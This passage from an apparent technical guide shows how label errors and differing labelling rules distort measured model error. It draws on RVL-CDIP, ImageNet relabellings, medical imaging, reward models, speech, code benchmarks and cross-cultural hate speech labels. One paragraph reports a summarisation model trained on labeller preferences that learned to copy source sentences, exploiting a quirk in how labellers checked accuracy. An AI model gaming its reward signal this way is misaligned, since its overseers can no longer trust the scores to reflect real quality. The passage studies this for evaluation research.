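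They found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. No category fitted 5.2% of the pages, a different category fitted 3.8%, and more than one category fitted 1.5%. The mistakes were systematic. Of the 3,878 letters that received a new label, 84% became memos. The criteria describe the boundary between letters and memos as often unclear, so another team might have relabelled fewer letters.

Of the 40,000 test pages, 1,166 received a new category. The table shows how two models trained on the original labels classified those pages. LayoutLMv3 reads a page's text, layout and image, while the simpler model uses only word counts. The error rates cover the 36,446 pages with a single usable label, and the identity gives the rates for the original labels.

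| | LayoutLMv3 | Word-count model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the original label on relabelled pages | 75.8% | 56.8% |
| Gives the corrected label on relabelled pages | 15.7% | 34.6% |
| Error by original labels | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Error by corrected labels | 5.4% | 8.8% |

The stronger model gains more from the wrong labels, 1.9 points compared with 0.7 for the weaker one. The published accuracies for LayoutLMv3 show little of this gain, falling only from 94.8% to 94.6% when the labels are corrected. This is because the 94.8% includes 3,553 pages on which the model did much worse, and which Larson and Leach removed because they had no single clear label.

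The most accurate published model on this test scores 98.8%, or 480 errors. The review found label errors on 4,317 test pages, so that model must have given the original label on at least 3,837 of them, or 89%. Some of those pages fit several categories, so the original label may be acceptable. But a classifier that gave the corrected category on all 1,166 relabelled pages would have a measured error of at least 2.9%, more than twice that model's 1.2%.

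Models can learn to assign labels that a page's content doesn't support. Some pages in the collection contain only a notice that the image is unavailable online. These pages fit none of the categories, but most are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements.

Other pages carry identification codes from the litigation, which show roughly where a page sat in the archive and so give a clue to its original label. Erasing the codes lowered the image models' accuracy by 12 to 18 points on the 3,553 pages without a clear label, but by only 2 to 4 points on the rest. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, so the measured error is low partly because the models remember pages.

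Larson and Leach also tested the models on 1,002 pages from outside the original collection. Retraining on corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on these pages from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because it stopped misclassifying handwritten pages. On the original collection, correcting the labels and retraining had raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points.

Confident learning found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels in this test set, because a model that has learned a mistaken rule assigns high probability to the mistaken labels. In ImageNet, too, experts judged 16% of a sample of unflagged images to be mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the total closer to 20% than to their original estimate of 6%.

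### Splitting the data by labeller

A cheaper check than relabelling everything is to test the model on labels from people who contributed nothing to its training:

1. Store an anonymous labeller code with every label, including the individual votes behind a majority label.
2. Divide the labellers into groups, for example five, with similar amounts of data.
3. Train on four groups' labels, but keep some of the items they labelled out of training.
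4. Measure the error on those items, and then on new items labelled by the fifth group.
5. Repeat until each group has been left out once, and report the gap for each group as well as the average.

The first step is to record who labelled each example, which has to be done when the labels are collected. Nobody recorded who labelled the RVL-CDIP pages, though Larson and Leach think it was probably library staff.

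Testers also need to keep the test items out of training. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes two common ways to divide the data. An instance split puts each text in only one part of the data but lets the same labellers appear in all parts. An annotator split puts each labeller in only one part but lets the same texts appear in all parts, as does the author split in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025). Under an annotator split, a model may have trained on another person's label for a test item. That can lower its error on unseen labellers and hide a gap between seen and unseen labellers, so both groups should be tested on new items.

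Some study designs can't measure the gap in error rates between labellers seen and unseen in training. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studies models that predict how each individual labeller would answer. Its algorithms need at least one training label from every labeller, so its test scores don't measure error on unseen labellers. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) evaluates such models on both seen and unseen labellers.

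If several people labelled each item, testers can score the same answer against one vote from a labeller who also labelled the training data and one from a labeller who did not. Both scores then cover the same items, so any gap between them must come from items on which the two votes differ. As a related safeguard, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* estimates the best achievable score from half of each item's labellers and scores the classifier against the other half. If the classifier beats the estimate by more than chance would explain, test labels may have leaked into training or the estimate may be too low.

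Error may be higher on unseen labellers because they follow a different rule, because they are careless, or because they received harder items. To separate these explanations, a tester can train the model twice, once with some of a person's labels and once with none, and compare the error on that person's remaining labels. Carelessness and hard items affect both runs, so much lower error in the first run suggests that the model has learned something particular to that person.

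An average gap of zero can also hide disagreement between labellers. Suppose five people each label a fifth of the crockery photos, assigned at random. Four label tea bowls as cups and one labels them as bowls. The classifier learns the majority's rule whichever person's labels are held out for testing, and it gets 4% of photos wrong for other reasons. Its error is 10% when the dissenter's labels are held out and 4% when anyone else's are, for an average of 5.2%. An ordinary random split also gives 5.2%, because a fifth of the tea bowls in its test set carry the dissenter's label. The average gap is therefore zero, and the disagreement is visible only in the separate results for each person.

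The classifier in this example has no information about who labelled a photo, so it can't adjust its output to that person's rule. Larger gaps are likely when the labeller can be identified from the items themselves.

### Datasets whose labellers wrote the questions

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets for which workers both wrote text and supplied answers. OpenBookQA has 5,457 multiple-choice science questions written by 84 workers, and CommonsenseQA has 11,096 everyday-knowledge questions written by 132. For MNLI, 380 workers wrote about 400,000 sentences that follow from a given sentence, contradict it or do neither. All the experiments used BERT, a language model that was then close to the best on these tasks.

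Telling the model who wrote each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. The model could often recognise the most productive workers from their writing, especially on CommonsenseQA, but was poor at this on MNLI.

In the main experiment, Geva and colleagues left some workers' examples out of the training data and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They chose five sets of five workers who had each written few examples, and tested on one set at a time.

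| Dataset | Change in accuracy when the test workers were unseen, across the five sets |
|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −12.4 to −23.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Only OpenBookQA shows a consistent drop, and its largest drop comes from a test set of roughly 44 questions. On CommonsenseQA, repeated runs on the same workers varied by about as much as the changes in the table.

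To find out whether some workers had written harder examples, Geva and colleagues left each of the five most productive workers out of the training set in turn. They moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's examples back into it, keeping its size constant. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five workers on both question-answering datasets, so their questions weren't inherently too hard for the model. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the differences there came mostly from difficulty. Geva and colleagues think MNLI may be less affected because it is much larger and depends less on a few prolific writers.

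Someone who writes a new question changes the input as well as the label, so these gaps may partly come from unfamiliar wording rather than a different labelling rule. Labellers who only choose an answer for an existing item leave fewer of their own patterns in the data, so the drops on OpenBookQA don't reliably predict the gap they would produce.

### Reward models and the people who train them

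A reward model predicts how much people would like a chatbot's response. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to train the chatbot. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used one to build OpenAI's InstructGPT and tested whether the reward model worked for labellers who had not labelled its training data.

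"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" divided its labellers into five groups with similar amounts of data, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of training labellers with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%, so the error rate was 2.8 points higher for held-out labellers (30.4% against 27.6%). An appendix appears to swap the two accuracy figures, but the main text is clear. Training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is about as often as the models predicted their choices correctly.

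People outside the team would probably have produced a larger gap. The labellers had all passed the same screening, which favoured people who agreed with the researchers. They also worked from the same instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The 2.8-point gap is therefore the difference between testing on labellers who supplied the training data and testing on new labellers from the same pool.

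Ouyang and colleagues also hired people from the same suppliers without screening them. These new labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the training labellers did. This is some reassurance that the screening didn't bias the result, but a modest difference in judgement wouldn't have changed which model was preferred overall, because the training labellers chose the largest InstructGPT model's responses 85% of the time.

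The same labellers can apply a different rule when their instructions change. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Splitting the training data by labeller can't show the effect of such a change.

A comparable test of a current reward model is hard to find. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) measures, as several recent studies have, how often a model correctly ranks two responses in preference data it didn't see during training. This measure requires new comparisons but not new labellers, so a reward model could do well by learning the habits of people who labelled both the training and test sets.

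Testing on unseen labellers doesn't help when all labellers share a bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether a language model can stand in for human labellers, calls this a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. In its simulations with a shared bias, the method still approved models that were worse than the humans less than 5% of the time. But the simulations had known correct answers, which real labelling projects usually lack.

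In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to write summaries using choices made by labellers from the company Scale AI. Scale's labellers also judged the results, which the researchers called "perilous" because a model can learn to exploit quirks in the labelling. When choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with Scale's labellers 46% of the time on summaries of online posts and 38% of the time when choosing the most positive text.

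The labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the online posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying usually kept a summary accurate, and the labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. If half of Scale's labellers had judged a model trained on the other half's labels, they would probably still have preferred the copied summaries, because both halves had the same instructions.

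## Finding differences in labelling rules between training and test data

ImageNet's "canoe" class contains different boats in training and in testing. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the training images mainly show canoes, but many show kayaks and other boats. Researchers use the validation set for testing because the test set's labels are secret. All 50 validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks, which have no class of their own in ImageNet.

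Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, on these images. It classifies a photo by comparing it with the name of every class and choosing the closest match. When the class was named "canoe", OpenCLIP put 48% of the kayak photos in it. When they renamed the class "kayak", it put all of them there. The photos and official labels stayed the same, so the other 52% had counted as errors only because of the class name.

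This is posterior drift for OpenCLIP, because people who write captions usually call a kayak a kayak. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, it is mostly a change in inputs, because kayaks are labelled "canoe" in both the training and test sets but are much more common in one of them.

Four checks help to find such differences. They are listed from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Compare the instructions, dates and label sources of the training and test sets.
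2. Read 20 to 50 items per class from each set.
3. Count how often each pair of classes is confused in each direction.
4. Give the model the official rule and see which errors disappear.

### Instructions, dates and sources

Sometimes the difference is stated in the written labelling rules. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, built a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina. One of its tasks was to flag swelling at the centre of the retina, which graders identified by fatty deposits nearby. In the set used to tune the model, a deposit counted if it lay within two disc diameters of the centre, but in the validation set it had to lie within one. A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye. A deposit one and a half disc diameters from the centre was therefore grounds for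 referral in the tuning set but not in the validation set.

A reader could predict from the two definitions that a model tuned on the wider one would refer too many patients. On the validation set, it wrongly referred 97 eyes and missed only 4. But Krause and colleagues had also chosen a sensitive setting for the model, which catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. That could produce the same pattern. Regrading the 97 eyes by the two-diameter rule would show how many of the errors are due to the wider definition.

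Comparing the documentation for ImageNet's training and validation sets wouldn't have revealed the difference in how kayaks were labelled. The ImageNet team collected both sets by searching the web for each class name and asking crowd workers to confirm that the object was in the picture. The workers saw a definition and a link to Wikipedia but no alternative labels. The only difference visible in the documentation was that the validation images were collected up to three years later.

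Written definitions can also differ from what the labellers did. The dictionary behind ImageNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photos in that class show sunglasses.

### How many items to read

If a share p of the items in a class follows a different labelling rule, a reader who looks at n random items from that class has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one such item.

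| Share of the class that follows another rule | Chance of seeing one in 20 items | Chance of seeing one in 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% |

A reader who finds none in 50 can be about 95% confident that the share is below 6%. Reading both sets matters because 50 kayaks labelled "canoe" in the test set might look like a loose but consistent use of the word to someone who hasn't seen the canoes in the training set. Reading also reveals differences unrelated to labelling. For example, 34 of the 50 validation images in the "planetarium" class show the same building in Buenos Aires.

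Whoever checks the labels has to be able to recognise what the items show. When Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to check four classes from the weasel family, the expert accepted 68% of the labels for "mink", 44% for "weasel", 32% for "polecat" and 2% for "black-footed ferret". Most of the animals labelled as black-footed ferrets, a wild species, were domestic ferrets. Someone who couldn't tell these animals apart would have found little wrong with the labels.

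### Confusions that run in one direction

A difference in labelling rules usually produces errors in one direction, such as bowls labelled "cup", while accidental slips may occur at similar rates in both directions. Counts alone can mislead, because a common class offers more chances for slips than a rare one. With 1,000 bowls and 100 cups, a slip rate of 2% in each class gives 20 bowls labelled "cup" and only 2 cups labelled "bowl". Testers should therefore compare rates as well as counts.

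Krause and colleagues give an example in which the labels differed even though the people were the same. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photos separately on a five-step scale of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The majority grade from the first round differed from the consensus on 113 photos and was milder on 97 of them. Slips alone would probably have produced more grades that were too severe than too mild, because most of the eyes were healthy and a healthy eye can't be graded too mildly.

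In judging whether the disease was at least moderate, the majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases in the consensus and added 10 false ones. The two sets therefore differ in 35 of 1,813 labels, so switching between them can't change any model's error rate by more than 1.9 points. But switching did affect comparisons between models. Krause and colleagues measured how reliably a model gave a higher score to an eye with at least moderate disease than to one without. An earlier model scored 0.952 by the majority labels and 0.942 by the consensus, while the improved model scored 0.986 by both, so the improvement looked about a quarter smaller by the majority labels.

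Adding up all disagreements can hide rules that pull in opposite directions. A separate panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same photos, and their majority differed from the specialists' consensus on 193. It was milder on 114 and more severe on 79, which might pass for noise with a slight lean. A specialist who reviewed the disagreements gave a cause for each, and the most common causes look quite different:

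| Cause | Ophthalmologists' grade milder | Ophthalmologists' grade more severe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) | 63 | 6 |
| Dust or lens artefacts | 6 | 33 |
| Microaneurysm or bleeding? | 16 | 14 |

The ophthalmologists tended to overlook the smallest signs of disease and to mistake specks on the lens for disease. Only the last row looks like random disagreement. It therefore helps to sort disputed items by what they show before counting how many disagreements go in each direction.

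### X-rays labelled from reports and from images

Makers of large X-ray collections often save money by taking labels from the written reports on the images. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen et al., 2021) compared labels from reports with labels from images for 500 chest X-ray studies. Five radiologists looked at each image and voted on which conditions it showed. Another radiologist read only the summary of the report and marked the conditions it mentioned. Any condition not mentioned in the summary was counted as absent.

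| Condition | Present by image, absent by report | Absent by image, present by report |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened heart and central chest) | 223 | 5 |
| Enlarged heart | 101 | 15 |
| Lung opacity | 100 | 50 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 26 | 49 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 11 | 65 |

A program that reproduced the report labels perfectly would have an error rate of 45.6% on enlarged cardiomediastinum when scored against the image labels.

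Jain and colleagues trace much of this to the instructions. The radiologist who read the reports had to mark only the most specific condition, so a patient with an enlarged heart wouldn't also get the broader label "enlarged cardiomediastinum". The radiologists who read the images marked every condition separately. But based on the counts in the table, the report labels include at most 65 clear cases of an enlarged heart, 50 that match the image labels and 15 that don't, so the instruction can explain no more than 65 of the 223 disagreements. Many of the rest may be conditions that the doctor who wrote the report saw no reason to mention. In intensive care, for example, doctors often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed.

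For fluid, the disagreements go in the opposite direction, with the report labelled positive and the image labelled negative. A doctor who has seen yesterday's X-ray may write that the fluid has decreased, which counts as a positive report, while someone who sees only today's image may find too little fluid to mark. The right label depends on whether the hospital wants a description of this image or of the patient's condition.

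The direction of disagreements doesn't always give such a clear signal. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), two groups of radiologists labelled 1,000 studies, one from the images and one from the reports. The group using reports labelled 239 studies normal that the other group labelled abnormal, and 194 the other way round. A question as broad as "is anything abnormal?" can mix several differences that partly cancel out.

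Software that extracts labels from radiology reports also introduces mistakes. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from CheXpert, a public collection labelled this way. One rejected the labels of 61 images and the other rejected those of 60. At least one of them rejected the labels of 70 images, and for 64 of these the original report supported the radiologists. The sample was small and deliberately balanced, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole collection, but it suggests that better text extraction would fix many of these labels without anyone having to decide whether labels should follow the reports or the images.

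### Giving the model the official rule

If a model makes errors because it follows a different labelling rule from the official one, giving it the official rule should remove those errors and leave most others in place. This test requires only a second run for a model that takes instructions or class names as text. Renaming "canoe" is one example. Kisel and colleagues also raised OpenCLIP's accuracy on one class from 42% to 82% by changing the class name from "vespa" to "motor scooter".

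The new names were chosen by trial and error, so some of the gains may come from picking whatever worked best on those images. A tester can avoid this by choosing the wording on half of the items and measuring the effect on the other half. The tester should also check for changes in the errors in neighbouring classes. Renaming "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot" raised accuracy on "espresso machine" from 50% to 72%, although the name "espresso machine" stayed the same. A new name could also lead a model to assign photos to the wrong class. For instance, some photos in the "paddle" class show kayaks, and a model might assign them to another class if that class were renamed "kayak".

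An analyst can't give new labelling instructions to a classifier with fixed outputs, but can try to translate its labels. Jain and colleagues did this for labels that software had extracted from X-ray reports. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each image label from all the report labels, so it can learn, for example, that fluid in the lungs implies lung opacity. They measured agreement by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Translation raised the score from 0.69 to 0.81 for lung opacity, left it at 0.65 for fluid around the lungs, and lowered it from 0.53 to 0.47 for fluid in the lungs. Translation can restore a broader label that someone was instructed to leave out, but it can't remove the influence of an earlier X-ray on a doctor's report.

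The largest rise was for enlarged cardiomediastinum, from 0.20 to 0.67. A program that always answered "present" would also score 0.67, because about half of the images have this label.

Errors that disappear when the model is given the official rule may still be harmful. If users want that rule followed, the model also needs to be given it in deployment.

### ReImageNet

If models trained on ImageNet have learned its labellers' habits, new labels should raise their measured accuracy less than that of models trained mainly on other data. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, tested this on all 50,000 images in the validation set. Seven trained labellers marked every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. The new labels, called ReImageNet, contradict about 12% of the original ones, including those of the 3.8% of images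 that show nothing from any of the classes.

The table gives accuracy on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label.

| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, a general multimodal model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP, trained to match images with text | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained on ImageNet | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
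| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

The images with no valid class provide further evidence. EVA-02 gave the original label on about 75% of these 1,886 images and GPT-5.4 on about 40%, based on comparing the models' scores with and without them. This 35-point gap could partly be due to EVA-02 being better at choosing the nearest available class, but EVA-02 leads by only 16 points on images that kept their single original label.

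One rival explanation is that the new scoring is more generous. A third of the images have several valid labels, and an answer that matches any of them counts as correct. A model that names the keyboard in a photo labelled "computer mouse" is now marked correct, and GPT-5.4 had more errors that the new scoring could count as correct.

The published figures set a minimum for this effect. Images that kept a single, unchanged label can't contribute to the gain. On the 2,763 images where a single new label replaced the original, GPT-5.4 gave the new label 46% of the time, so these images can add at most 2.65 points to its gain of 5.10. At least 2.45 points must come from images with several accepted labels. Generous scoring may therefore explain half the gain or more, but it can't explain why EVA-02 gave the new label on only 36% of the images with a single replacement label. On images with a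 single unchanged label, EVA-02 was right 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 81%.

The other rival explanation is that suggestions from models influenced the labellers, which Volkov and colleagues acknowledge is possible. The labellers could see OpenCLIP's 20 best guesses for each image while labelling, and they saw guesses from multimodal models in a later round of checks.

An experiment in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such suggestions might matter. This companion study covers 625 of the classes and found a similar pattern, with a gain of 6.0 points for GPT-4o and a loss of 0.1 for EVA-02, though it counted every answer as correct on images with no valid class. In the experiment, labellers looked again at the images whose original label they had rejected, with suggestions that included GPT-4o's answer but didn't name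 their source. On images with a single new label, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34% to 55%. Either GPT-4o's answers were pointing to things the labellers had missed, or the labellers were too ready to accept a plausible answer. A control group that looked again without suggestions would have helped to separate these explanations.

Older labels can also be used to test this rival explanation. Volkov and colleagues scored the same models against four relabellings from 2020 and 2021, before capable multimodal models were available. In the table, accuracy by the original labels covers all the images in each collection, while accuracy by the new labels leaves out images with no valid label. This difference adds a little to most of the gains.

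| New labels | GPT-5.4, original → new | EVA-02, original → new |
|---|---|---|
| ReImageNet | 71.3% → 77.6% | 90.7% → 91.4% |
| ImageNet ReaL | 71.3% → 77.5% | 90.7% → 91.4% |
| Multi-label annotations | 71.2% → 78.2% | 90.7% → 96.3% |
| ImageNetMultiLabel | 71.3% → 73.9% | 90.8% → 84.7% |
| Label Errors | 40.2% → 59.9% | 63.2% → 76.9% |

GPT-5.4 gains more than EVA-02 in every row, so suggestions from multimodal models can't be the whole explanation. On images where a single new label replaced the original, GPT-5.4 also does better than EVA-02 by 1 to 13 points in all four older collections. The size of the changes varies much more between sets of labels. EVA-02 gains almost nothing with two of the sets, but with the others it gains 6 or 14 points or loses 6. The claim that models trained on ImageNet benefit less from relabelling is therefore much safer than any particular estimate of how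 much less.

The expert's labels for the weasel family show the same pattern, though the sample is small, at 159 images with one accepted label each. Scoring against these labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.1 percentage points and EVA-02's by 6.9. On the 112 images whose label the expert kept, GPT-4o and EVA-02 were about equally accurate, at 88% and 90%. On the 47 whose label the expert changed, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and EVA-02 57%.

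### Experts, novices and crowd workers

On some tasks, even a model that perfectly imitates one group of labellers would score poorly against another group's labels. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) found this for ratings of argument quality in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*. They used one group's average rating of each argument in place of a model's output, as if a model had imitated that group perfectly, and compared it with another group's average. Their main data are 304 arguments from online debates, rated from 1 to 3 by experts, students new to the subject and crowd workers.

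The table gives results for overall quality. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated over everyone in the groups named.

| Groups | Agreement | Imitator's average error, in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.44 | |
| Novices | 0.23 | |
| Crowd workers | 0.14 | |
| Experts and novices | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Novices and crowd workers | 0.08 | 0.48 |

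The largest error on these arguments, 0.71, was between experts' and novices' ratings of how effective an argument is. That is very large on a scale from 1 to 3, where a program that always answered 2 could never be off by more than 1. Experts and crowd workers tended to favour the same arguments, but the experts' ratings barely predicted the novices'.

Different standards are only one possible cause. According to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), the novices were students who worked from simplified definitions, so the groups differed in their instructions as well as their expertise. Each of the 108 students was assigned 10 of 320 arguments, so a typical argument had only about three novice ratings, compared with ten from crowd workers. Averages of three ratings vary a good deal by chance, which makes the imitator look worse. Comparing two halves of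 the novice group with each other would show how much of the 0.69 is due to chance.

Expert and novice ratings were almost unrelated, which is also a reason to check the data. Some students rated the wrong set of arguments, and attaching a few ratings to the wrong items could make a real relationship look weaker. The check takes little effort and should come before any conclusion about what novices value in an argument.

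### Speech and code

Speech recognition has labelling rules too, in the form of transcription conventions. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words in the official transcript

Suppose an official transcript of 1,000 words includes 30 instances of "um" and 10 amounts written like "twenty five dollars". A program trained on subtitles leaves out every "um" and writes "$25". Each "um" counts as a missing word, and each amount counts as three errors because one word replaces three. These differences in style add up to 60 errors, even if the program recognizes every word correctly. If it also gets 40 other words wrong, its word error rate is 10%.

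Suppose a tester removes every "um" from the official transcript and writes its amounts as the program does. The transcript shrinks to 950 words and the only remaining errors are the 40 misheard words, so the error rate is 4.2%. The tester could have noticed the difference in labelling rules from the direction of the errors, since the program often drops "um" and never adds it. Whether 4.2% is the better figure depends on the users. Someone making subtitles would prefer it, but a researcher studying hesitation needs every "um" and should count the missing ones.

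For code, the official label often comes from running tests. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which uses tasks from real software projects, count a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. The project's maintainers may apply a different rule. They may reject a patch that passes but is slow or hard to maintain, and they may accept one that fails only because a test expects different wording in an error message.

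Suppose a model writes 200 patches and 120 pass the test. The maintainers would accept 80 of those, along with 10 that fail. The measured error is 80 in 200, or 40%, but the deployment error is 110 in 200, or 55%. If those 10 failing patches pass once the exact wording of the error message is added to the task, the model had been following a different rule from the test.

*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly a program's running time and memory use grow with its input. Ordinary tests can miss this requirement, because a program may pass every test on small inputs and still be useless on millions of records. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 solve more than 70% of programming contest problems at the first attempt, but only 4.8% of tasks that also specify how running time or memory use may grow. These are different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how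 many passing programs a maintainer would reject.

The benchmark's labels also depend on a choice of rule. Chambon and colleagues run each program on larger and larger inputs and fit a curve to the measurements, whereas a programmer would usually work out the growth from the code. In samples of 125 programs, the measured labels matched human labels on 84% of programs for running time and 82% for memory. A model that always gave the human answer would therefore have a measured error of about 16% on running time. Some of the mismatches may be faults in the measurements, and others may be real effects of how Python runs the code. Someone would have to read the programs on which the labels differ to tell which.

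## Checking whether the labellers' country or culture changes the result

Suppose the second-hand shop opens a Japanese website, and its crockery classifier has an error rate of 4% on a British test set and 9% on a Japanese one. Japanese and British labellers may sort tea bowls differently. The Japanese photos may also show more tea bowls, and the Japanese instructions may use a word that covers different objects from the English "cup". Any of these differences could cause the gap. To find out whether the labellers' country matters, a tester needs people from both countries to label the same photos, under the same instructions, in a language they all know well.

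### Labellers, content and language

Few datasets allow this comparison. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for datasets in which people judged whether text, images or chatbot replies were harmful. Of 1,062 candidates, only eight recorded both the labellers' demographics and where they came from. Four used a crossed design, in which people from different countries label the same items. One used a nested design, in which labellers from each culture judged a different set of images. If one country's labellers report more stereotypes in a nested design, their images may simply contain more of them.

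*From Languages to Geographies* (2024) finds that English hate speech datasets over-represent posts by people from some countries and under-represent those from others, relative to the world's English-speaking population. Recruiting labellers from many countries doesn't correct this, because it doesn't change which posts they label.

Differences in language can also be mistaken for differences in culture. A foreign panel that misses an insult because the idiom is unfamiliar will seem more tolerant than it is. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) examined Wikipedia comments labelled by both native and non-native speakers of English. Native speakers called 16.9% of them toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%, a wider gap than between men and women or between younger and older labellers. Non-native speakers mostly come from other countries, so these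 figures can't separate the effect of language from that of culture.

### Hate speech labels from five countries

For *CREHate*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same 1,580 English posts as hate speech or not. Of these posts, 980 came from an existing, mostly American collection. The other 600 were Reddit and YouTube comments, 150 from each of the other four countries. All the labellers first read the United Nations' definition of hate speech. Five people from each country labelled each post, and the majority's choice became that country's label.

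All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. One country disagreed with the other four on 25.5%. For example, only the South Africans labelled as hate a comment calling one of their country's political parties a terrorist organisation. The countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3%. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. The identity for the bias therefore implies that replacing Singapore's labels with South Africa's could move a model's error rate by up to 26 percentage points.

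Much of this disagreement is unrelated to nationality. Lee and colleagues drew random panels of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring country. Two random panels agreed on about 81% of posts, compared with 79% for the average pair of countries. So about 19 of the 21 percentage points of disagreement between countries would probably remain if nationality made no difference. The effect of nationality is clearer between Singapore and South Africa, which disagreed with each other on about seven percentage points more posts than random panels did.

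The countries agreed on 76.2% of the newly collected comments on average, compared with 80.5% of the mostly American posts. A test set of American posts may therefore understate how much the labellers' country matters elsewhere. But the way Lee and colleagues selected the new comments explains part of the gap. Two local people labelled each candidate comment, and they had disagreed on a third of those selected.

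To find out why the countries' labels differed on 692 posts, the researchers read 400 of them. They judged that 47% contained cultural context, such as local slang, politicians or stereotypes. Among these posts, the most common reasons for disagreement were personal bias on a divisive topic (31%), sarcasm (30%) and missing information (18%). Among the rest, the most common were sarcasm (37%), personal bias (19%) and swearing (16%). Reading a sample of the posts on which all countries agreed would have shown whether cultural context is more common among disputed posts.

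The table gives some models' macro-F1 scores, in percent, against each country's labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "hate" and "not hate". The first three models are general language models that Lee and colleagues prompted without further training. Twitter-RoBERTa is a smaller model that they trained on the labels.

| Model | Australia | Britain | Singapore | United States | South Africa |
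|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| FLAN-T5 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| OPT-IML | 56.3 | 57.8 | 56.3 | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa, trained on that country's labels | 75.6 | 74.3 | 67.5 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa, trained on all labels with a country tag | 78.5 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 70.7 |

GPT-3.5's scores differ by at most 1.6 points between countries, although any two countries' labels differ on at least 16% of the posts. This suggests that its answers matched each country's labels about equally often on the disputed posts. The posts counted as mistakes still change with the country, which a tester who saw only the scores could miss.

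The model in the bottom row received the country's name as a tag in front of each post, which is one way of giving it the official rule. With the tag, Twitter-RoBERTa's average score rose by 4.1 points, but that of BERT, an older model, rose by only 0.7. The tagged models also learned from five times as many labels, and a run with the tags shuffled would show how much of the gain came from the extra labels alone. The trained models were tested on only about 237 posts, so an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Most differences between countries in the lower two rows are within that margin.

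### Individuals differ more than countries

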